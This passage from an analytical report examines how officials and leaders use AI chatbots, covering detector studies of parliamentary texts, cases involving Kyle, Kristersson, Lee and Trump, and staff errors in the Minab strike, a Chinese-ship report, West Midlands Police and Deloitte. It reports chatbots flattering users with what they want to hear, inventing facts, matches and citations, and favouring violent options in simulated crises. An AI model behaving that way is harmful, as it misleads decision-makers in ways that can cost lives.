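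Surveys by software vendors are especially prone to this error. Vendors often recruit respondents from among their customers and event attendees, who are more likely than others to use AI. They also benefit from a high figure, because officials who read that most of their colleagues already use AI may feel late in buying it. Vendors can raise the figure by asking a broad question, such as whether an organisation "uses AI" anywhere. A department that sorts its post with AI could truthfully say yes even if nobody there had ever asked a chatbot for advice.

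### AI-written text in parliaments

AI-text detectors avoid the problem of self-reporting because they work on published texts. In *AI arrives in Parliament* (October 2026), Sandle asked what Sweden's "chatbot lawmakers" could mean for Canada. Suvanto and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on Sweden. They examined Swedish written motions, which are proposals by members of parliament, and written statements from the British Parliament.

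The researchers began with 1,400 texts from each country that predate ChatGPT. They had an AI model summarise each text and a model write a new text from the summary, then trained a program to tell the human versions from the AI ones. The program gives a weight to each word and pair of neighbouring words. It adds up the weights in a new text and classifies the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more. They then ran it on 13,565 Swedish motions and 4,209 British statements from 2021 onwards, first on whole texts and then paragraph by paragraph.

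| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| British statements, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| British statements, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| British statements, January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the flags in the earliest row for each country are almost certainly false alarms. If the false-alarm rate has stayed the same and the program catches every AI-written paragraph, the true shares in the latest period are about 8.5% of Swedish motions and 13% of British statements. If the program misses some paragraphs, the true shares are higher. The researchers also searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, and found no text that disclosed the use of AI.

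*MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, puts the number of Swedish motions written with AI help at about 300 of some 3,000 in the latest session, with no significant differences between parties. The study excluded motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were about half of the total. The release also calls the British texts motions, but they are written statements. Ministers normally make these, so the British figures are more relevant to people at the top of government than the Swedish ones.

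The Economist ran spoken contributions of more than 100 words from several parliaments through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The Canadian Press reports that Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate among the countries compared. Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian republication of the article, gives a figure of about one word in ten for British parliamentary debates.

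Smith (2026), a journalist who covers the Canadian parliament, wrote in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the Canadian figure seemed high. Detectors make mistakes, and Canadian members use so many stock phrases that a program might mistake their speeches for AI writing. A smaller test in Wales eases the concern about detector errors. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran 600 contributions to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, through Pangram. It flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1% on speech of that kind.

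Of the 300 later contributions, Pangram flagged 43 as wholly or partly AI-generated, including prepared replies by Welsh ministers. The rate was 1% for 2024–25, 15% for early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. Each rate seems to be based on about 100 contributions, so the true post-election rate could easily be 20% or 35%. Some of the final increase may also be due to new members who wrote with AI before they were elected.

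Other detectors may do worse. *how does congressmember use ai* found that detectors raised too many false alarms on speeches in the US Congress, and instead tracked words that AI models overuse. It acknowledges that a rise in these words does not prove a rise in AI use. People who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary.

Smith also notes that Canadian members rely heavily on scripts others wrote. Party leaders' offices supply talking points, and civil servants write speeches on some bills for backbenchers. An AI-written speech may therefore reflect how an aide works, and the member who reads it out may not know that AI was used.

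Even when politicians use the chatbot themselves, a detector measures AI drafting, not AI advice. The AI texts that Suvanto and colleagues used for training all began with a summary of a person's own points. A member who works that way has already decided what to say, and the AI only supplies the wording. If a minister asks a chatbot whether to support a bill, follows its answer, and writes the speech explaining the decision without AI, the detector would not flag the speech. Detectors can therefore overstate how much politicians take AI advice in some offices and miss it completely in others.

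### Accounts and spending

An often-cited British government figure comes from a 2024 Cabinet Office report, quoted by Pérez-Ortiz, in which 37% of departments were actively using AI and about as many were piloting or planning it. The figure is now only of historical interest. It also covered AI of every kind, and because it counted departments, a department with one small project counted as much as one where everyone used a chatbot.

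According to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox, the British government's own chatbot for officials, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. That is at most five messages per user a week, a modest average that could hide a few very heavy users. By October the government was closing Redbox down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants, and the Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini. Officials' overall use of AI was probably growing as Redbox shut down, so Redbox figures alone would be a misleading measure of it.

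Such numbers also measure access better than use. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reports that the Parliament is building a platform to give its members approved access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Every member could soon have an account, including those who never use it.

Spending records provide some evidence of demand for chatbots in government. *ChatGPT найчастіше використовують американські конгресмени* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNBC report, says that offices, committees and institutional accounts of the US House of Representatives spent at least $113,740 on AI tools in the year to 31 March 2026, including about $100,580 on ChatGPT. Staff used such tools for tasks such as writing memos, summarising and analysing legislation, preparing for hearings and sorting policy research. Members might act on much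 of this material, so it is closer to advice than a speech is.

The total is only about $260 for each of the chamber's 435 seats, and it almost certainly understates use because it excludes free accounts and AI bundled into larger software contracts. These omissions also make comparisons risky. Democratic offices spent more than three times as much as Republican ones, but Republican staff might be using free or bundled tools instead.

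### Use that leaves no record

If a minister consults a chatbot on a private phone, the department's accounts will not show it, and the department may be unable to find the prompts even if it wants to release them. AlgorithmWatch quotes research on European public administration which found that "autonomous and often undocumented use" of generative AI was already widespread. Such use sometimes comes to light by accident. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 someone photographed a special adviser to the British prime minister editing a speech with ChatGPT, and the prime minister's office had to issue a statement.

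People can also use AI without thinking of it as AI. An aide who clicks a button in an email program to summarise a long thread might truthfully say in a survey that they never use chatbots. If the summary leaves out an ambassador's objection, the minister may still make a worse decision.

Better wording would catch some of this. A survey could ask whether, in the past week, any AI feature on any device had suggested, summarised or drafted something that the person then used at work. An information request could ask for prompts about the ministry's business on any device, regardless of who owned it, instead of prompts written in an official capacity. A ministry might still refuse, but it would find it harder to answer that there were none. Its record-keeping duties determine whether it has to keep such prompts.

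### Why a count of users does not measure over-reliance

Even a perfect count would show only how many people use AI advice, while over-reliance depends on what they do when the advice is wrong. Suppose one ministry has 500 chatbot users, another has 100, and each user receives ten wrong answers a year. If users in the first ministry each catch nine of the ten, it acts on 500 wrong answers. If users in the second each catch only two, it acts on 800. By a survey's count, the first ministry would appear five times as reliant on AI, although the second makes more mistakes because of AI and its over-reliance rate is 80%, compared with 10% in the first.

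Heavy chatbot use can also cause problems without over-reliance. Euronews reports that in 2024 the Swedish Social Democrat Olle Thorell used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers. Critics complained that this overburdened the ministers' staff, who have to answer within a set time.

Wildberger's one to two hours a day are just as hard to interpret. Four or five rounds of prompting could mean that the minister questions each answer and discards most of it, or that Claude's way of organising the problem gradually replaces the minister's own, which would be hard for the minister to notice. To find out which, a researcher would need Wildberger's original notes, Claude's replies and the final paper, and would then have to work out which of Claude's ideas were wrong.

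## Reported cases of leaders and ministers consulting chatbots

Reports about individual leaders can be more informative than counts of users, because some include the question, the answer and the decision that followed. The best-known cases since 2025 came to light through an information request, an interview, a president's own post, an anonymous official and a photograph taken on a train. None provides good evidence that a chatbot changed a leader's decision, but they suggest that leaders turn to chatbots for quite different reasons, some of which have little to do with wanting advice.

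### Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT

This case is the most fully documented because New Scientist obtained ChatGPT's answers as well as Kyle's questions. Kyle asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help a minister in his post reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. ChatGPT listed ten obstacles to adoption, including poor awareness of AI, worries about regulation and a lack of government support. It suggested two science podcasts, The Infinite Monkey Cage and The Naked Scientists.

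Critics objected to a minister taking policy advice from a chatbot. Kyle's department replied that ChatGPT did not replace the full advice that officials gave him. That is easy to accept for the definitions, which an official could check in a minute. (Two physicists who read the explanation of "quantum" for New Scientist thought it was good.)

Kyle's question about businesses is closer to policy. It presupposes that adoption is slow and calls for a list of obstacles to remove. A chatbot could answer it accurately without mentioning that some firms may have good reasons to wait. That omission would matter little if Kyle also read his department's own research on businesses, but it would matter more if the list influenced what the department chose to study. Nobody has publicly linked a policy to any of the answers.

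### Kristersson's second opinion

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told an interviewer that he used AI quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* quotes him as saying he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should "think the complete opposite". He named no particular decision, so the public doesn't know what the answers were or whether they changed anything.

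Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things makes people overconfident in it, and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Signe Krantz, writing in the newspaper Aftonbladet, objected that chatbots tend to write what users seem to want rather than what they need to hear. Prime Minister Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them only to get a rough idea.

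Dignum's remark about voting is the weakest of these objections, since Swedes don't vote for the prime minister's human advisers either. Kristersson remained accountable for his decisions. The warning about overconfidence is more serious, but it is a prediction about how the habit would affect him over time, which his interview could not confirm or refute.

Krantz's objection has better evidence behind it, from the tests of sycophancy. However, a leader who asks whether to think the complete opposite is inviting the model to disagree, which is roughly the role Janis wanted leaders to give someone in the room. The leader's remark doesn't show whether he told the chatbot which plan was his own. Gizmodo also raises the possibility that he was only trying to look up to date, in which case he may have used chatbots less than he implied.

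### President Lee asks Gemini

The South Korean case began as a dispute about who should sit in on Cabinet meetings. At the start of October 2026, the country abolished its prosecutors' office and set up the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October, the investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung.

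Heads of investigative bodies had usually stayed away because they might have to investigate the president or ministers. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, no prosecutor-general attended in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs attended only three times. Lee had been trying to change this for months. Opposition parties argued that Kim's attendance would undermine the new agency's independence.

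The next morning, Lee published a post on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) reports that the post cited the article of the constitution that places executive power in a government headed by the president. The post also cited provisions of the Government Organization Act on the president's power to supervise agencies, and one that lets the heads of important agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak about their work if the prime minister designates them.

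Besides listing the law, Gemini's answer called the case against attendance unconstitutional and a piece of sophistry, according to *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026). In a separate post, Lee argued that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard agencies already attended, and he promised not to direct individual investigations.

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) collects several of the replies, and Chosun Ilbo obtained another.

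| Who asked | What they asked about | What Gemini answered |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the chiefs can attend | Opposing their attendance denies the president's authority over the executive |
| Kim Jae-won, opposition party official | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality | It could create the impression that they are not independent |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, opposition lawmaker | The investigation chief's participation | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
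| Chosun Ilbo | Whether it is right to have the chiefs attend | It is uncommon under the Cabinet's rules, and in principle they are not among those who attend |

Other opponents changed the subject to President Lee's criminal trials, which the courts had halted when he took office. The leader of the main opposition party reported that Gemini's response to him was that the trials should "of course" resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller party, asked why South Korea didn't just replace the president with Gemini.

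On 22 October, Lee said he had posted Gemini's answer to show that his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts, not because he needed it to tell him what to think. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that Lee "only checked facts on laws" and had not asked an AI how to govern. *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* (박, 2026) reports that Sung also said Lee already believed the argument and had made it publicly at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October.

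### Did the answers contradict each other?

Most of the answers in the table can be true together, because the politicians used the same chatbot to argue about different questions. Lee asked about legal power, whereas Kim Jae-won asked about public confidence, and a law can permit something that damages confidence. Even the answer given to Chosun Ilbo may be compatible with Lee's, if the chiefs do not attend regularly but may come when the prime minister designates them.

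Sung's defence holds for the articles of law, which anyone can look up, but not for the word "unconstitutional", because a law that allows the chiefs to attend does not oblige the president to invite them. Lee replied that supervising the state is a president's duty as well as a right, so abandoning it would violate the constitution. But earlier presidents presumably supervised their prosecutors without seating them at Cabinet meetings. According to 观察者网, a civic group that usually supports the governing party similarly argued that the president's authority over the agencies doesn't in itself justify having their chiefs attend.

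Na Kyung-won, another opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". This is plausible because a user's apparent view can strongly affect a model's answer, but contrary answers to differently worded questions can't prove it. Kim Jae-won's question was no more neutral than Lee's. Chance could also have played a part. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) quotes an analysis by the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions.

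A fair test would be to ask Gemini the same neutral question 20 times, each in a new conversation on an account with no memory of the user. If Gemini called the objection unconstitutional 18 times, the answer Lee received would be typical. If it did so only twice, either Lee's prompt had steered the model or he had received an unusual answer by chance, and the exact wording of the prompt would help to show which.

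Some critics objected more to Lee's choice of adviser than to the wording. 이 reports the complaint that an answer from a private company's AI had replaced an official legal review in a dispute about the limits of presidential power. Lim (2026), in *Stop saying these things about AI*, points out that South Korea has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars. Lee's post gave the impression that he had consulted neither first, though Lim doubts that Lee actually decided that way.

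Lee probably didn't fully trust Gemini. In April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google laboratory that develops it, that its answers sometimes missed the question. His case hardly counts as reliance under the definitions used in experiments. He held the same view before and after he got the answer, so the weight of advice, which measures how far advice shifts a person's judgment, has no value.

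### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

The American case has much higher stakes but much thinner evidence. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a *Time* profile of Donald Trump, describes a private Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage.

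The following month, Trump ordered the mission that seized Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told Time that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

The account of the conversation depends on one unnamed official, who paraphrased a single answer from a session that lasted hours. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that Time printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Trump has said little about his own use of AI. According to Han, when reporters asked him in September 2026, he said that he used AI but didn't want to tell them how.

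Some retellings went further than Time's account. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) makes a causal claim in its headline. Its opening sentence also says Trump spent hours on whether Venezuelans would celebrate, whereas Time reported that he spent those hours on his presidency and legacy in general. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) is more careful, noting that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

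Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok the question, so he opposed Maduro's government before he consulted the chatbot. In a phone interview on 3 January 2026, he said the team had "rehearsed and practiced like nobody's ever seen" (Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Calls in for a Live Interview on Fox and Friends*, 2026). Rehearsals take time, but he did not say when they began. If planning for the raid began before the meeting with Musk, Grok cannot have started the planning, although a reassuring answer could still have removed a late doubt. The chat logs might help clarify this, and two senior House Democrats have asked the White House to preserve them.

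Trump's reported question, about how people would react, was also narrower than the decision whether to send troops. An intelligence analyst might well have given the same answer about an unpopular ruler, in which case using Grok would not have changed what Trump heard on that point.

The prediction that many people would celebrate seems to have been right. Tomazin objects that events turned out messier than it suggested, because Venezuelans still had not had a free and fair election by October 2026. But the prediction did not cover who would govern them a year later. If Trump treated it as though it did, he read too much into an accurate answer to a narrower question. That mistake would not count as over-reliance on the usual definition, because the advice was correct.

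Trump's reported admiration for Grok may matter more than the answer it gave, because it could affect how he treats its next answer. One easy success is weak evidence of skill. Suppose he had thought Grok equally likely to be an excellent or a mediocre forecaster, and that an excellent one would have predicted celebrations 95% of the time and a mediocre one 90%. Seeing the prediction come true should then have raised the chance that Grok was excellent from 50% to about 51%. Musk's presence would not have encouraged scepticism, as he had an obvious interest in the president being impressed.

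### A speech draft on the train to Cardiff

Photographs that showed an aide to British prime minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT led to a smaller dispute. A fellow passenger took them on 13 November 2026, before Burnham spoke to Welsh Labour in Cardiff. The Mail on Sunday published them and reported that the aide wanted ideas to make the speech more emotive.

Downing Street replied that the aide had asked ChatGPT for comments on an existing draft, and that none of its suggestions appeared in the speech Burnham gave. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that Burnham writes most of his own speeches, but the statement did not identify who wrote this one.

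If the government is right, ChatGPT did not influence the words Burnham spoke. This claim is much easier to test than any claim about Trump's reasons for a raid, because anyone with the earlier draft, the suggestions and the speech as delivered could compare them. The suggestions concerned tone, so even if they had been used, they could have made the speech more emotive without changing the policy it defended.

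### Information, confirmation and borrowed authority

Leaders may consult a chatbot to get information, to confirm what they already think, or to have an authority to cite against someone else. Over-reliance would look different in each case.

A leader who seeks information doesn't know the answer and has no strong view about what it should be. Kyle's request for definitions fits this description. So does the American senator Tommy Tuberville, who told The Washington Post that on long drives he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as public health insurance. The danger is that the chatbot gives a false or incomplete answer and the leader has no reason to doubt it. Ordinary fact-checking helps, but only if someone knows that the leader asked the chatbot.

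A leader who seeks confirmation already favours a plan and wants either to know whether it is sound or to hear that it is. Fact-checking is less useful here, as in the rent-freeze example. Asking what the leader would have done with the opposite answer would reveal more. If Grok had predicted that Venezuelans would take up arms against American troops, would Trump have asked his generals to reconsider? If not, he was seeking reassurance, even if he didn't realise it.

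Kristersson's use of a chatbot for a second opinion could belong to either group. It could even be the opposite of seeking confirmation, if he wanted criticism of his plans and changed some of them as a result.

Borrowing authority means citing a chatbot to persuade other people. Lee's post is the clearest example, and his statement that he already had the answer supports this reading. Sung's explanation, that Lee was checking facts, sounds more like seeking information. Both explanations could be accurate if Lee checked what he already believed and then published the result because it matched.

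A leader who cites a chatbot to lend authority to a position may not be relying on the AI at all, but the audience might over-rely on it. Cheng and colleagues found that people can mistake an agreeable chatbot for an objective one, so a president could reasonably expect a chatbot's answer to have some influence on the public.

The chatbot's verdict carried very little weight in Lee's case, because anyone could get another one for free. Lee's opponents got the opposite verdict from Gemini almost immediately, and according to Lim, people ridiculed Lee's method rather than the policy. By contrast, a formal opinion from a government lawyer has an author who can be questioned and whose reputation suffers if it is wrong, and opponents can't get the opposite opinion from the same office by rephrasing the question.

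The post may have had more effect inside the government. Any ministry lawyer who had doubts about the chiefs' attendance would now have known that the president had publicly endorsed an answer calling such doubts sophistry. 김 (2026), in *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라*, reports that Lee Ki-in, who leads a small opposition party, asked where the president's aides had gone, leaving him alone with a chat window. That was a political jibe, and the aides may well have advised the president at length, but any aide who disagreed would have found it harder to say so after the post.

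| Case | Likeliest use | What is known of the leader's earlier view | What would show whether the AI mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle | Information | Little | Policy papers from before and after the prompts |
| Kristersson | Confirmation, or a search for objections | Nothing, as he named no decision | Plans that he changed after asking |
| Lee | Borrowed authority | He stated it in public eight days before the post | Earlier chats, and any legal advice he sought or skipped |
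| Trump | Unclear | He was already using force against Venezuelan boats | The chat log and the date he approved the raid |
| Downing Street aide | Help with editing | A draft already existed | The draft, the suggestions and the final speech |

### What the leader would have done without the AI

To show that a chatbot changed a leader's decision, we would need to know what the leader would have done without it. A case report describes only what the leader did. Experiments can provide the missing comparison, but nobody can repeat the events of December 2025 without Grok.

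A leader who carries out a plan after a chatbot approves it might have done so anyway. Suppose 100 leaders ask a chatbot about a risky plan, and it favours the plan every time. Seventy have already decided to go ahead, 20 have decided against, and none of them change their minds. The other ten are undecided and follow the chatbot's advice, though five would have gone ahead without it. A journalist could truthfully write about any of the 80 leaders who go ahead that the leader asked, the chatbot approved and the leader acted. Yet the chatbot changed the decision in only five of those 80 cases, or about 6%.

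The share could be far higher among leaders who are really undecided, so the same story can be harmless in one office and alarming in another. Evidence of how firmly the leader had already made up their mind is therefore more useful than further detail about the conversation.

Reports also tend to miss some kinds of influence completely. If a leader decides against an operation on a chatbot's advice, there is no event to trace back to the chatbot. If a leader doesn't consult an ambassador because a chatbot has already agreed with the plan, discovering this would require knowing whom the leader would otherwise have asked, which is seldom recorded.

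Participants' accounts are not a reliable guide to what would have been decided without the AI, because a government has good reason to insist that it made no difference and opponents have good reason to insist that it decided everything. Leaders may not know themselves. In an experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, most specialists left the AI agent out of their justifications, and a president might similarly remember Grok's reasoning as his own.

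Publicity also skews which cases are reported. Lee was ridiculed after showing the public an answer, while Trump declined to explain how he used AI and gave reporters much less to examine. Other leaders may decide it is safer to say nothing, which would leave a public record made up mostly of careless users, enthusiasts and people whose staff talk to journalists. These five cases therefore can't show how often leaders consult chatbots or how often it goes wrong.

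A dated record of the leader's earlier view is the best substitute for knowing what he would have decided without the chatbot. Lee's remarks on 13 October are strong evidence that his opinion didn't come from the post of 21 October, and they are better evidence than a denial because he made them in public before the controversy over Gemini began. They don't show whether an earlier chat had influenced him, or whether the chatbot affected his decision to hold firm once the criticism started. Without an answer that called his critics' argument unconstitutional, he might have offered a compromise or written much the same post in his own words.

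## Reported cases of AI errors that reached decisions through staff

It is hard to prove that a chatbot changed a leader's mind. A false statement in a staff paper is easier to trace, because staff pass it on in writing and people can often work out later who wrote it, read it and acted on it.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a false claim that had come from a chatbot. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

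CNN reported that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). According to CNN, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. For the write-up, the analyst went back to AI and had it put this conclusion into the format that intelligence reports normally take.

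That second use may have done as much damage as the first. Officers who see the usual format can normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, but AI can produce the format without anyone doing that work. They would probably have been more suspicious of a chatbot transcript.

Officials examined the report properly only just before the operation was due to start, when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. The officials found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot that got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation.

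The analyst could have caught the mistake most easily, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. A colleague could have made the same comparison before the report went out. After that, the mistake was harder to catch, because a reader needed both access to the underlying intelligence and a reason to ask for it. According to Schuler, CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

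Researchers have seen models choose violent options in simulated crises. In this case, people worked out the military response themselves, based on a single factual error by the chatbot.

All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story have more support than others. In the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plans to intercept the ship, two of them described the preparations to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

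There is fairly good evidence that forces prepared an operation based on a bad report and then stopped. The claim that a war might have followed is one person's judgement. The story also can't show that AI made this kind of mistake more likely. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and an analyst working without AI could have misread the same manifest.

### The school in Minab

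On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults, reported by KEYT. The UN mission said that two cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

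Bloomberg published an investigation in September that drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's findings, so the claims below about AI's role are allegations by Bloomberg's sources. The site's history is better established because anyone can check it against satellite images.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A Washington Post analysis of satellite imagery, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. Public images could therefore have revealed the mistake for about nine years.

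Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's finding that some American analysts noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility.

Bloomberg's sources said the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software, then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations.

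People had at least two more chances to stop the strike. Specialists in civilian harm could have assessed the site but never did, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Michigan Public (2026) had reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent such accidents. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officers were also warned in messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the target lists.

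Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

### How much of the Minab error was AI's?

The chatbot in the ship case generated a false claim, while Maven, according to Bloomberg, repeated one that people had left in a database. The American military has made that kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address.

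If AI made the Minab strike more likely, it probably did so by letting staff propose targets faster than others could check them. In a hypothetical example, a team that can compare 50 sites with fresh imagery in a day could check half of a list of 100 targets in that time, but only 5% of a list of 1,000 produced with the help of software. Commanders could have slowed the proposals to match the checking, or hired more people to check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the project from which Maven grew, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports his complaint that, as early as 2017, hardly anyone could be found for targeting jobs.

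If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, trust in a machine can't be the whole explanation. Commanders who knew the data were old and went ahead anyway were overruling the people who had warned them. The two explanations are compatible, though, because when software produces a target list in minutes, a request to spend a few hours rechecking one site looks like an obstacle.

Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that investigators examined AI models, alongside other data tools, as a possible cause of the mistake. It adds that Claude does not directly create targets. It also reports that intelligence officers are expected to verify old targeting data with newer imagery, a check that should have caught the mistake.

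The official response has been slow. An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, and KEYT reports that Central Command had the investigators' findings by April. In May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). AP (2026) reported in July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a publication date.

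Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Whether that helps depends on the data the AI checks. A system that compares each target with recent images might have detected the school's playground, but one that relies on the same database would have wrongly confirmed that the site was a military base.

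### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The city council, police and other services use the group to assess the risks of public events. West Midlands Police had advised that the match was high-risk, based partly on an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

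The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI, and blamed the mistake on a Google search. Guildford corrected this in a letter to the committee in January 2026, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

The force had weeks to check the match against a list of West Ham's past fixtures, which anyone could have done in a minute. The police inspectorate's review found that the force had shown confirmation bias, collecting evidence for a ban it already favoured, and that it had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans in other ways. This bias may explain why nobody checked the invented match, which supported the ban.

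For the same reason, the chatbot may not have changed the outcome. The advice relied much more on disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and a force that wanted a ban could have argued for one without mentioning West Ham.

### Deloitte's false references

The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising benefit claimants who miss obligations such as appointments. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

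In a corrected version published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, which it had not mentioned in the first version. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The unchanged recommendations are reassuring if they came from Deloitte's own examination of the system, with the references added as background. But it is odd for a report to lose some of its evidence without its conclusions changing, and a civil servant reading the first version could not have known which references mattered. The false quotation is the most serious error, because the review dealt partly with whether the penalties followed the law. Nobody has shown that the department made a worse decision because of it.

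### Time, disclosure and blame

| Case | Time to check | Did readers know about the AI? | Who found the error | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Probably short | Apparently not, until just before the operation | Officials, before anyone boarded | Nobody, as far as is known |
| School in Minab | Years to correct the record, but minutes to compile a list | Maven's users did | Some analysts, but the correction never reached the database | The people killed and their families |
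| West Midlands Police | Weeks | No sign that they did | People outside the force, after the decision | The fans, and later the chief constable |
| Deloitte | Months | No | An academic, after publication | Deloitte, which lost part of its fee |

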